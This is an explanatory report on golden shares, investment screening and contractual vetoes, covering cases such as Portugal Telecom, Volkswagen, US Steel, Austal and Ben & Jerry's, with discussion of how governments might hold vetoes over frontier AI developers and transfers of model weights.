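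The position changes if the state is behind the trust. The government might, for example, require the veto by statute or make it a condition of selling a public stake. In the Dutch case, the special shares were written into the articles of two companies, as a private veto would be. The European Court of Justice still treated them as state measures because they resulted from decisions the government had taken during privatisation. A government that helped design a "private" trust would face the same argument, which would be harder to answer the more the government had shaped the trust's powers.

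A state that buys a minority stake in a developer and negotiates a veto as part of the deal is a harder case, because it could say that it acted like any other investor. Britain lost with a similar argument, that states may do business on the same footing as private parties, but a statute had given the minister control over the company's articles. A negotiated stake would at least test the argument better.

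### What an EU state would have to write for an AI developer

Tim Oswald, in Verfassungsblog's *The Return of Golden Shares and Global Politics* (2025), calls the Belgian share a potential blueprint for lawful golden shares. Most of its design would suit an AI developer, but it would need changes where model weights behave differently from pipelines.

The state would first have to persuade the Court that the company's technology posed a serious threat to public security, since none of these judgments concerns AI. A risk that a buyer could use the weights to attack hospitals or power grids would fit the case law fairly well, but a wish to keep a national champion under domestic ownership would not. The Commission argued in the BAA case that states may not use the exceptions for purely economic ends.

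Next, it would have to name the protected decisions. A veto over everything the developer did would have the same problem as the TPG share. A list limited to models above a published capability threshold would be easier to defend, and it could cover selling, licensing or pledging their weights. The veto should also reach foreign subsidiaries. The right that Le Maire described at ENGIE covers French subsidiaries. That may be enough for pipes in France, but a developer can store its weights in any country.

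The Belgian model fits AI developers worst on timing. Belgium told the Court that notice of a sale did not suspend it, so the company could in principle go ahead during the 21 days the minister had to object. That is tolerable for a pipeline, but model weights can be copied so quickly that an objection on day twenty would come too late. The state would therefore need a standstill that began with the notice and ended automatically if the minister did nothing. The Court accepted a suspension of up to eight working days in the Belgian boardroom procedure, but only when the government's representatives asked for one. A standstill on every listed transfer would go further and look more like prior approval. The state's best argument that nothing milder would work is probably the speed at which weights can be copied.

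The boardroom procedure is the closest precedent for a veto over training or deploying a model. Belgian representatives could challenge management decisions because the country had energy policy guidelines for judging them. An EU state could publish guidelines on dangerous capabilities, put observers on the developer's board and let them challenge a training run that broke the guidelines. Without such guidelines, the minister would have the kind of discretion that led the court to rule against the Elf share. A full explanation of a decision might reveal what a dangerous model can do, but a minister who gave no reasons would probably lose in court, so the state would need a way to show judges sensitive evidence without publishing it.

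Common EU rules could weaken the state's case. The Court noted in the Dutch ruling that states can rely on the general interest only where EU legislation does not already provide the measures needed to protect it. Belgium avoided a version of this problem because the deadline for applying a new EU gas directive had not yet passed when the Commission sued. The EU's AI Act now sets common rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission could argue that the Act leaves little room for a national veto. The state would have to identify something the Act does not do, such as stopping a particular transfer of weights before it happens.

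Even a lawful golden share could make it more expensive for a developer to raise money. Oswald argues that investors, including those who pose no security risk, will demand a discount from any company that a government can partly control. Frontier AI developers need a great deal of outside capital, so the discount matters more to them than to a gas network. Oswald prefers investment screening, which can single out buyers but does not apply to a developer that never sells a stake.

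## Portugal Telecom and Volkswagen: what replaced the golden share

The European Court of Justice can rule that a golden share breaks EU law, but only the government or the company can remove the share from the company's articles. Portugal lost its case over Portugal Telecom in July 2010 but still had a say over the company's biggest deal three weeks later. Germany lost a case over Volkswagen but kept the most useful part of its veto. Other governments gave up their golden shares more readily, usually where another law protected the same interest, as investment screening often does today.

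### Portugal Telecom: a veto that lasted four weeks

Portugal privatised its national telephone company in five stages from 1995. In June 2002 the Court ruled against Portuguese rules that, among other things, required investors to get the state's permission to buy more than 10% of a privatised company. The government repealed those rules in 2003 and 2004. It kept a special class of shares in Portugal Telecom's articles that let it veto certain decisions, according to Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), an economics consultancy's study for the European Commission.

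The veto mattered in 2010 because of Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile operator. Portugal Telecom and the Spanish company Telefónica each owned half of Brasilcel, a Dutch holding company that owned about 60% of Vivo, and Telefónica wanted Portugal Telecom's half.

| Date in 2010 | Event | Price for the half-share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Telefónica makes its first offer | €5.7 billion |
| Early June | Second offer | €6.5 billion |
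| 29 June | Third offer | €7.15 billion |
| 30 June | Shareholders approve the sale and the government vetoes it | €7.15 billion |
| 8 July | The Court rules against the golden share | |
| 16 July | The third offer expires | |
| 28 July | The companies sign a deal | €7.5 billion |
| 27 September | Telefónica pays the first instalment | €4.5 billion of the €7.5 billion |

Before the government used its veto, it asked state-owned bank shareholders to vote against the sale, according to *An Iberian falling out*, a journal account of the dispute. Shareholders approved the sale anyway. Telefónica's *Significant Event* (2010), a filing with the Spanish market regulator, reports 73.9% of votes in favour on a turnout of 68.7% of the share capital, so holders of roughly half the company backed the sale.

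The Portuguese government then used the golden share for the first time, as CIOL's *Portugal blocks Vivo sale, court battle looms* reported. The prime minister, José Sócrates, said the government was acting "in the national interest" (Hatton, 2010, *Portugal blocks Telefonica bid for Vivo*). France had lost the Elf case over almost the same words. According to Telefónica, Portugal Telecom's board told the shareholders' meeting that the veto was illegal.

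The ruling came eight days later, in a case the Commission had started in 2008, long before Telefónica's bid. MLex's *Court of Justice Statement* (2010) reports the judges' finding that the golden shares gave the state influence over the company's decisions and so discouraged investors from other member states. The ruling did not cancel the shares. RTTNews' *EU Court Rules Portuguese Government's Golden Share In Portugal Telecom Illegal* reported that Portugal had about three months to comply before the Commission could start a new case, which might end in daily fines. Telefónica's offer had only eight days left. When it expired, Portugal Telecom asked for more time and Telefónica refused, according to Reuters' *Telefonica gives up on PT's Vivo stake* (2010).

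The companies agreed on a price of €7.5 billion on 28 July. Fierce Network's *Telefonica wins Vivo for €7.5b* reports, citing the newspaper El País, that the Portuguese government cleared the deal before either board approved it. So ministers were still approving the sale twenty days after the Court ruled against their right to block it.

The final price was €1.8 billion above the first offer, but Telefónica had added €1.45 billion of that before the veto. In the four weeks after the veto, it added the other €350 million, raising its offer by about 5%. The gain was smaller than that if Telefónica would have paid the earlier offer in full at closing, because the new deal spread the money over more than a year. Telefónica's *Agreement with Portugal Telecom* (2010) set payments of €4.5 billion at closing, €1 billion in December 2010 and €2 billion in October 2011. Portugal Telecom could take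 the last payment three months early by giving up about €25 million, which implies an interest rate of roughly 5% a year. At that rate, the later payments were worth about €120 million less than cash at closing, which leaves a gain of around €230 million.

Telecompaper's *PT to sell Vivo to Telefonica, buy stake in Oi* (2010) reported that Portugal Telecom also agreed to buy a stake in Oi, another Brazilian operator. The Oi stake served the national interest if that meant a Portuguese presence in Brazil, but the veto failed if it meant keeping Vivo. As with Britoil, the government blocked a deal and later accepted a better one, although here most of the visible benefit went to the company's shareholders. Portugal later abolished its golden shares under the terms of its rescue by international lenders, according to ECGI.

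The Portuguese veto applied to Portugal Telecom's decision to sell, wherever the asset was, so it stopped the sale of a Brazilian business that the company held through a Dutch company. A veto on the same terms could cover model weights that an AI developer stores abroad.

### Volkswagen: the blocking minority that survived

Germany's veto over Volkswagen did not depend on a golden share. The law that privatised the carmaker in 1960 changed the ordinary rules on voting and board seats in three ways:

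- Nobody could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares they held.
- Resolutions that need 75% of the shares represented at a meeting in other German companies needed 80% at Volkswagen. A shareholder with slightly more than a fifth of the votes could therefore block them.
- The federal government and the state of Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board, which oversees the managers, as long as they held any shares at all.

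The federal government and Lower Saxony each owned 20% of Volkswagen when the law passed. The federal government later sold its stake, while Lower Saxony had 20.94% of the voting shares at the time of Oxera's study. Under the law, a bidder could buy 60% of Volkswagen, cast only 20% of the votes and still need Lower Saxony's agreement for any major change. Just Auto describes the law as a barrier to Porsche, which tried to take over Volkswagen in 2008. Porsche's bid failed, and Volkswagen later bought Porsche.

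The Court ruled against all three provisions in October 2007. According to the European Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (2007), the judges found that the voting cap and the blocking minority together gave the two public shareholders considerable influence for a smaller investment than general company law would have required, which could deter investors from other member states. The board seats had the same effect, because general law would have given the two governments at most three seats between them. Germany argued that the law protected workers, minority shareholders and jobs at Volkswagen, but it lost because it did not explain why any of these aims required a privileged position for the state.

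Germany then repealed the voting cap and the board seats but kept the 80% rule. The Commission objected and went back to the Court in 2012, asking for a fine of about $365,000 for each day Germany took to amend the law, according to Courthouse News. The Commission also complained about provisions in Volkswagen's own articles that were equivalent to the law's, according to EUbusiness' *VW law guide*.

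The Court dismissed the case in October 2013. According to Hamilton (2013), it reasoned that the 2007 judgment had found the blocking minority unlawful only in combination with the voting cap, so Germany had complied by repealing the cap. The judges rejected the complaint about the articles as inadmissible. OSW, a Warsaw research institute, read the ruling as confirmation that the veto was compatible with the free movement of capital in *Germany will uphold the veto over Volkswagen's strategic decisions* (2013). The reasoning supports a narrower reading, because the Court decided that Germany had obeyed the earlier judgment and did not test whether an 80% rule would be lawful if the Commission challenged it alone.

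Lower Saxony's position is still the most durable in these cases, perhaps mainly because the state owns about a fifth of Volkswagen and shares in its profits and losses, whereas a golden share costs its holder nothing. That stake makes the veto easier to defend but much harder to copy. A government that wanted the same position at a frontier AI developer would need to buy a very large stake and never let it fall below the threshold for a veto. Even then, the veto would cover only matters put to a shareholder vote, so the board could train or release a model without the state's agreement.

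### Why some governments gave up and others fought

Portugal and Germany were unusually stubborn in responding to the Court's golden-share rulings. Werner (2017) studied how governments responded to all eighteen. Earlier research on other rulings had found that compliance depended on pressure from groups that stood to benefit and on the harm from leaving the law uncertain. For golden shares, Werner found that the decisive factor was instead whether the government had another legal means of protecting the same interest.

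According to ECGI's summary of the study, France could give up its share in Elf because it already screened foreign investment in energy. Germany and Italy had no comparable fallback, and both fought for years. ECGI also cites Britain's shares in water and electricity companies, industries that regulators already oversaw. This example fits the argument badly because those shares had expired on a fixed timetable by 1996, before the first of the eighteen rulings, so the Court did not force Britain to choose between giving them up and fighting to keep them.

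Werner's cases come from only five countries, and governments don't acquire fallback laws at random. A government that cares about an industry is more likely both to have passed a screening law and to resist a ruling, so the effect of the law is hard to separate from the effect of the government's interest. Still, the argument explains why the same judgment could end one share within months and start a decade of litigation over another. It also suggests that a government is more likely to defend a veto over an AI developer if no other law lets it reach the same decisions.

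Oxera looked at what happened to companies after their golden shares ended. Its best evidence comes from Britain, where the government held golden shares in twelve regional electricity companies and ten water companies. Each share capped any one holder's stake at 15% and lasted about five years. The electricity shares ended on 31 March 1995, and within two years other companies had taken over or merged with eleven of the twelve. Seven of the buyers were American. Nine of the ten water shares ended on 1 January 1995. The first bid for a water company came two months later, but buyers took over only two of the ten in the first two years.

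Oxera then measured abnormal returns, the movement in a company's share price beyond that of the market. Prices rose on 14 December 1994, when the conglomerate Trafalgar House said it was considering a bid for Northern Electric in anticipation of the expiry of the golden shares in the electricity companies. Northern's abnormal return that day was 10%, and the other eleven companies averaged 6.6%. Shareholders evidently expected buyers to pay a premium that the golden shares had prevented. Prices did not react on the day the golden shares expired, because investors had known the date for years.

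This evidence has limits, most of which Oxera acknowledges. Northern had announced a 30% rise in its dividend two days earlier, which helps explain why its price was already climbing. Other news could affect share prices more than takeovers. In March 1995, the electricity regulator's plan for tighter price controls cut them by an average of 16% in one day. The study also could not establish whether the companies performed better under their new owners. The difference between the two industries shows that ending a cap permits takeovers but does not guarantee them. Analysts at the time thought electricity companies more attractive because they had plenty of cash, while the water companies had to borrow for investment.

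Oxera's second method, which compared six companies under special rights with similar companies elsewhere, was weaker. Four of the six lagged behind their peers, at least in operating performance, but BAA and the Portuguese cement company Cimpor did better than theirs. Oxera drew no strong conclusion because the comparison companies had different regulators and some were still partly state-owned. The Commission, which paid for the study, was suing governments over such rights at the time.

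Britain kept some control over these companies after the golden shares ended. In April 1996 it blocked the generator National Power's bid for Southern Electric because of concerns about competition. Southern Electric was the only one of the twelve companies to stay independent beyond the first two years. The government blocked the bid under general law that applied to any company, and governments have since followed the same model for security.

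### How investment screening took over

The EU's first regulation on foreign investment, from 2019, set up a system through which member states and the Commission could exchange information and comment on each other's cases. It did not require any country to screen investments, and national governments made the decisions. According to ECGI, member states notified 477 investments to the system in 2024. Weil's *Tighter Borders, Higher Stakes* (2026) reports that all 27 member states had screening laws by April 2026.

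EU negotiators agreed on a stricter version in December 2025. The Parliament approved it on 19 May 2026 and the Council on 8 June, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). It entered into force on 16 July, but member states have until 17 January 2028 to apply it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* makes foreign investment screening compulsory, including for AI. A foreign investor will need a government's approval before taking a controlling or influential stake in an EU company that researches or develops general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models. The same rule covers companies that build systems on those models. The first review is limited to 45 days, and an in-depth investigation can follow. Governments can approve a deal, attach conditions, prohibit it or unwind it after completion.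 Investors can challenge the decision in court.

The regulation also covers foreign investors' subsidiaries inside the EU, which investors could previously use to get around some national laws. It treats "special rights" held by a foreign government as one possible sign that the government controls an investor. So if the American government controlled an AI developer through a golden share and that developer tried to buy a French laboratory, France would have to notify the other member states and the Commission.

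Screening foreign investment restricts the movement of capital just as golden shares do, and the EU's screening regulation requires governments to justify it by the same standard of a genuine and serious threat. But the EU's legislators have accepted prior approval, which the Court usually found excessive in golden-share cases, because a foreign investment can give "irreversible access" to sensitive information or critical technologies, and acting afterwards would not work. A state that wanted to prohibit transfers of model weights until it had approved them could use the same argument.

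Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 goes further than the EU regulation in some respects. It applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones, and it covers assets as well as companies. Assets include ideas, information and techniques with economic value, and the Act lists source code, algorithms and software as examples. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, or to use it more than before, so a licence to run a developer's model weights would probably count as control. In July 2022 the business secretary used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

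The Act is stricter about share purchases than asset purchases. AI is one of the sensitive areas in which a buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, and such a deal is void if it goes ahead without clearance. Buyers of assets have no such duty. Ministers can call in an asset purchase for review up to five years afterwards, but they have to find out about it first, and by then the buyer may have copied the weights.

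### What screening misses

Screening laws apply to acquisitions, so they don't cover a developer's decision to train a dangerous model, use it internally, drop a safety commitment or change its public purpose. They also don't apply when founders or existing shareholders who already control the company change their minds about what it should do.

The EU regulation has further gaps even where another company is involved:

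- **European buyers.** An investor from one member state can buy a developer in another without review under the regulation, unless somebody outside the EU controls the investor.
- **Licences.** The regulation covers investments that let the investor take an effective part in managing or controlling the target. A company that pays for a copy of the weights and gains no influence over the developer probably falls outside it.
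- **Transfers within a group.** Internal reorganisations are exempt unless they place a new company from outside the EU in the chain of owners above the European one. A developer could probably move weights from a French subsidiary to an existing American sister company.
- **New laboratories.** A foreign developer that sets up its own European subsidiary needs no prior approval under the regulation, although member states may choose to require it.
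- **Foreign developers.** The target has to be a company established in the EU. If one American developer buys another, European governments can review only the part of the deal that concerns a European subsidiary.

National laws may close some of these gaps, and competition authorities can review some AI deals separately. A government can also use its approval of a deal to obtain a lasting veto over the company's later decisions, as the American government did at US Steel.

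## US Steel and Austal: two golden shares written in 2025

The US government acquired its first golden share in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel for nearly $15 billion. Unlike Britain in the 1980s, the US government had no stake in the company to sell, so it obtained the share through its power to block the purchase. The same year, the shipbuilder Austal gave the Australian government a veto over one subsidiary and an option to buy it.

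### Approval in exchange for a veto

Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets the president suspend or prohibit a foreign company's purchase of an American business if the deal threatens national security. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews such deals and can negotiate conditions to reduce the risk.

Nippon offered $55 a share for US Steel in December 2023, about 40% above the market price, and shareholders approved the sale by a large majority. The United Steelworkers union opposed it, as did Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump during the 2024 campaign. CFIUS could not agree on what to do, and Biden prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025. His order reserved the president's power to issue further orders, a standard provision that Trump used in April to start a new review. According to *Presidential Action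 Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025), no president had previously reopened a case that a predecessor had closed.

*Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump's order of 13 June, repeated Biden's finding that Nippon might harm national security. Trump needed that finding because section 721 gives the government no power over a deal that poses no national security risk. The order kept the purchase prohibited unless the companies signed a national security agreement close to the government's draft and remained "in compliance thereafter". So a breach years later could, in principle, revive the prohibition on a deal that Nippon has already paid for.

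The same approach would work for few AI developers, because Section 721 applies to foreign buyers. It gives the government no leverage over a developer that raises only American money or sells itself to another American company. The government also has to decide before the sale closes which later actions it will want to block, because its bargaining position is strongest then.

### What the charter protects

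The golden share is a single share of Class G preferred stock. Cravath, a law firm, describes it as a share that pays nothing and that the government cannot sell or transfer. The veto itself is in US Steel's charter, where a company cannot easily remove it. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025), a critical commentary, reproduces the relevant article from the version filed in June 2025. US Steel needs written consent for the following:

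| Protected decision | Time limit | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | None | None |
| Cutting, waiving or delaying the promised investment | None | Depends on the company getting its permits quickly |
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant | 18 June 2027 | Temporary idling; events outside the company's control |
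| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | 18 June 2035 | Same as for Granite City |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 | None |
| Making a material acquisition of an American business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers | None | None |
| Selling steel for less than 85% of a market index, averaged over six months | None | None |
| Taking direct financial help from the Japanese government | None | Commercial loans from state lenders; research in Japan |
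| Making material changes to how it sources steel and raw materials in the US | None | Changes meant to benefit the company, its operations or its customers |
| Departing from the government's recommendations on trade actions | None | None |
| Changing the charter | None | Changes that the security agreement provides for |

The drafters anticipated some forms of circumvention. US Steel may not take any of these steps "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise", which closes the merger route that a Delaware court allowed another company to use in 1940. Any such step it takes without consent is void from the start, so the government would not have to settle for damages.

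Other parts of the list are looser. The sourcing clause exempts any change meant to benefit the company, which could cover almost any change it would want to make. The protection for plants is temporary, even though the share is perpetual. The charter also refers to a national security agreement that the parties have not published in full, so outsiders cannot tell which charter changes are exempt from the veto.

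The companies' summary, quoted by Cooley and colleagues, also lists transferring production or jobs outside the United States. The charter article has no separate item for this, although the clauses on plants and sourcing would cover some of it.

### A veto that names one president

US Steel's charter requires the consent of Trump or his designee "at any time when Donald J. Trump is serving as President", and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. When the Associated Press asked why, the White House replied that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is" (*US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have*, 2025). The charter's wording contradicts that. David McCall, then president of the United Steelworkers, said Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation", according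 to Newsio (2025).

In November 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) named William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce Department official, as Trump's designee and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the one board seat that the golden share controls. Both appointments last only as long as the two men work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The companies had described the seat as one for an "independent director", and Shapiro may well be independent of Nippon, but he is hardly independent of the share's holder.

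Naming the president makes clear who is responsible for each decision. But it also gives the veto to someone with many other things to bargain over and elections to think about, and it means the veto passes from a politician to two departments whenever Trump leaves office.

### Granite City

The share had its first test within three months. In early September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that operations would stop in November, although it would keep paying them. Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, reports, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the company's chief executive, David Burritt. Lutnick told Burritt that he would not allow operations to stop and that Trump would use the golden share. US Steel reversed its decision within days. The company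 said it had wanted to "maintain flexibility" and had found a way to keep processing steel slabs at the plant.

The White House later said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", as Value the Markets' *The White House says it blocked US Steel's decision* reports. Nobody had to settle whether the charter covered the plan. Granite City had made no steel since 2023, when US Steel idled its last working blast furnace, and the company planned no layoffs. US Steel might have argued that the stoppage was temporary idling, which the charter allows.

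The threat worked better than the British Treasury's threats to BP over Britoil, which the Treasury's own advisers doubted it could enforce against a sole owner. Nippon owned all of US Steel from the start, but it could not use its ownership to avoid the veto because the charter covered specific acts at specific plants. Lutnick only had to withhold consent. Nippon also needed the government's goodwill for its trade cases and its conditional approval, so it could have lost far more than one plant by ignoring the call.

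Governing a company by threat has disadvantages. Lutnick issued no formal decision, so courts had no written reasons to review, unlike under the Belgian golden shares. A company that fears the holder may also give up plans the veto does not cover, or offer something in return that the public never hears about.

Lutnick seems to have learned of the plan only after US Steel had told its workers, and the government's board seat was apparently still empty. He had time to act because the plant was due to run for about two more months, far longer than an AI developer would need to publish its model weights.

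### The share since 2025

In December 2025 US Steel announced that it would restart one of Granite City's two blast furnaces. U. S. Steel (2025) attributed the decision to customer demand and "ordinary course of business planning". U. S. Steel (2026) reported that the plant was making steel again by 30 March 2026 and that the company had hired about 400 people to support the furnace.

It is hard to know how much the golden share contributed to the restart. If US Steel restarted the furnace because of demand, the September plan was badly timed and the veto did the company little harm. If it did so partly to please the government, the government gained more from its threat than the charter allows it to require, because it can block a closure but cannot order a company to relight a furnace. US Steel's own explanation does not settle the question, because a company that needs the president's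 consent has good reason to avoid sounding coerced.

Lutnick said in June 2026 that he did not think the government would "need to use" its rights and that Nippon was "absolutely" keeping its side of the deal, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. Nigel Lawson had made a similar prediction about Britoil in 1982. Lutnick's prediction fits poorly with the threat over Granite City, unless threatening to use the rights does not count as using them.

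The share then became a factor in the union's contract talks, which began in July 2026. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg Law report, quotes labour scholars who thought the share could help the union. The vetoes over plant closures and investment cuts already provide job protections that unions normally have to bargain for. They might also help the union at the rival steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs, which tends to settle on similar terms.

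According to the same report, the share does not stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants inside the United States, which was one of the union's main fears about Nippon. The company would have to keep its existing plants running, but it could presumably send them less work. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, called the share a "wild card" in the hands of a president who does not define himself by support for unions. Lee Adler of Cornell University said the constraints on the company were significant and would slow negotiations.

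The share can also be a burden to its holder. Noah (2026) argued in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that it put Trump "in a bind". A president who can refuse a plant closure will find it hard to tell voters that he isn't responsible for it.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that the deal threatened national security. The trade analyst Scott Lincicome, whom Techdirt quotes, wrote that the American military needs very little domestic steel and gets none of it from US Steel. This is a strong objection to the policy, but it would help little in a lawsuit because section 721 bars courts from reviewing the president's findings about security threats.

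The government's legal authority to take a golden share is less certain. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) notes that the statute lets CFIUS "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" that reduces a security risk. Previous administrations did this through contracts, but the wording does not rule out a share. An opponent could rely on the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly before the executive can claim a power of great economic or political significance. Harrell thinks the government's best protection is that the companies agreed to the deal and are unlikely to sue.

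The fullest defence is *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a 2026 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*. It relies on *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS*, a 2014 appeals court decision and the only binding ruling on the limits of section 721. That court required the government to tell a company what it had decided, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The comment finds no sign that the government failed to do this with Nippon. It also makes three arguments about policy:

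- **Consent.** A company can always abandon its deal if it dislikes the terms. But by June 2025 US Steel's shareholders stood to lose a large premium, and Harrell accepts that some companies may agree to government stakes under duress.
- **Precedent.** Earlier security agreements also required American citizens in certain posts, kept certain activities in the United States and let the government appoint some officers. This is true of several individual terms, but the comment itself calls the golden share the government's first. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews.
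- **Flexibility.** A fixed rule against closing plants would bind the company even if conditions changed, while a veto lets it ask for permission. Granite City supports the point, since the two sides reached a solution within days. But the holder decides when to be flexible, and nothing in the charter tells the company which arguments will succeed.

The comment concedes that golden shares may only rarely be the right solution, since they may not fix the most dangerous deals and may deter harmless ones. It does not address the charter's use of Trump's name, which is the hardest feature to defend on security grounds because any threat from Nippon's ownership would remain the same under a different president.

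Cooley and colleagues worry most that the government will use golden shares again. CFIUS could now demand one without the president, and they think it could "effectively nationalize" any business with a conceivable connection to national or economic security. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the government also held ordinary stakes in 40 companies, including Intel.

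### Austal: a veto with an option to buy

In 2025 Austal, Australia's largest defence exporter, set up what ECGI calls a "self-imposed golden share". It gave the Australian government information and veto rights over Austal's defence shipbuilding subsidiary. The government also received a call option, meaning a right to buy without needing the owner's agreement at the time, which it can use if control changes hands. ECGI calls the arrangement a "defensive shield" because it can discourage an unwelcome bidder.

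The US golden share is in US Steel, the company that Nippon bought, and gives Washington no say over Nippon's operations elsewhere. The Australian rights are narrower, because they cover only Austal's defence subsidiary. The more important difference is Australia's option to buy that subsidiary. If somebody bought Austal, the Australian government could let the takeover go ahead and then buy the subsidiary from the new owner. If US Steel's owner neglected its plants, the American government could refuse to let it close them, but the share gives it no right to take them over.

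At Britoil, ministers could either fight BP indefinitely or accept its promises. An option gives a government a third choice, and bidders know that in advance. A bidder that wants Austal's other business risks little, while one that wants the defence shipyards may not get to keep them, so ministers don't have to work out a bidder's motives before deciding whether to allow the sale.

The option also withstands some forms of circumvention that defeat a simple veto over a sale. Because the rights attach to the subsidiary, a merger or reorganisation higher up the group would not remove them. A change of control triggers the option, so a buyer could not defeat the government's right by completing the takeover.

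A buyer could still gain influence without crossing the threshold for a change of control. If the Australian government must pay full market value for the shipyards, it may decide it can't afford them, which would make its threat to buy them less credible than a veto that costs nothing. It would also need a plan for running the business or reselling it, though it has an obvious reason to keep a naval shipyard open because it buys warships.

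An option would protect an AI developer less well, because the previous owner could keep a copy of the model weights. The government would need to exercise the option before the new owner got access, and it could not force the researchers to come with the business.

Even for a shipyard, the option is worth only as much as the assets the subsidiary owns when the government exercises it. If Austal kept its ship designs, contracts and engineers in another part of the group, the government might end up buying little more than docks and cranes. The information and veto rights therefore have to let the government see and stop transfers of valuable assets out of the subsidiary long before any takeover.

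## Ben and Jerry's and J.Crew: assets moved beyond the reach of a contract

Private contracts can also give outsiders a say over a company's most valuable assets, and owners have found ways to move those assets out of the contract's reach. In 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and let an independent board guard the brand, but in 2022 it sold the brand's Israeli rights without the board's consent. The clothing retailer J.Crew pledged its trademarks to its lenders, then in 2016 moved most of the American ones to a subsidiary that owed those lenders nothing.

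### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on political causes since Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded it in 1978. Unilever (2000) announced an offer for the company of $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total. According to Food Online (2000), the founders said they would have preferred to stay independent but hoped the company's social role would grow under Unilever.

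Cohen later filed the full merger agreement in court as an exhibit to *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022). Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's through an American subsidiary, Conopco. After the merger, Ben & Jerry's kept its own board of eleven: the chief executive, seven independent directors known as Class I, two directors chosen by an outside organisation, Meadowbrook Lane, and one chosen by Conopco. The independent directors picked their own successors. The agreement set out who would make which decisions, and a separate clause near the end listed the outsiders who could enforce particular promises.

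| Matter | Who decided | Who could sue, apart from the two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" | Nobody |
| New products, recipes, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but a majority of the board could stop anything it reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand | Nobody |
| Removal of an independent director | A majority of the independent directors | Anyone on the board just before the breach |
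| Hiring and firing the chief executive | Conopco, after consulting a board committee in good faith | Nobody |
| Annual business plan | Conopco, if talks with the board and chief executive failed | Nobody |
| Finance, operations and everything else | Conopco | Nobody |
| Staying in Vermont for five years, paying a "liveable wage" | Fixed promises | Two named men, acting together |

The last column turned out to matter most. Conopco owned Ben & Jerry's outright after the merger, so the clauses on the mission and the brand were promises from a parent to its own subsidiary. If Conopco broke them, only Ben & Jerry's, which Conopco controlled, was clearly entitled to sue.

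The agreement gave two men, Henry Morgan and Jeff Furman, the right to sue with their legal fees paid, but only over matters such as staff benefits, layoffs, the company's presence in Vermont and a $5 million fund for suppliers with a social purpose. They had no such right over the mission or the brand. Reports at the time made the right sound broader. Food Online said two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement.

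### The sale in Israel

Ben & Jerry's board decided in July 2020 to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and the company announced the decision a year later. Several American state pension funds then sold their Unilever shares, and other shareholders sued Unilever for not warning them earlier. The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* reports that Judge Lorna Schofield ruled for Unilever. She reasoned that Unilever had no duty to disclose the board's decision because it still had operational control over whether to carry out that decision.

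At the end of June 2022, Unilever sold the Israeli business to Avi Zinger, the licensee who already made and sold the ice cream there. Zinger could sell it in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's sued within a week to stop the transfer of the brand and trademark rights, according to Fortune (2022).

Unilever maintained that the sale fell under its responsibility for finance and operations. The wording of the board's veto helped Unilever, because the board could prevent actions "by the CEO", including licensing the trademark, and the CEO had not made this sale. Ben & Jerry's had also granted Unilever's two parent companies an international licence on the day of the original merger agreement, so companies that the board had no power over already held some of the rights abroad.

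The board had a reasonable answer, because the agreement made it the custodian of the brand's image and barred Conopco from preventing Ben & Jerry's from meeting its obligations. The board could do little to protect that image if it could stop the chief executive from licensing the name but could not stop the owner from doing so.

No court decided which reading was right. In August 2022 Judge Andrew Carter refused to block the sale, because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. Zinger's packaging would not carry the English name, which made it less likely that customers elsewhere would blame Ben & Jerry's for his sales. The case settled in December, and Zinger kept the business.

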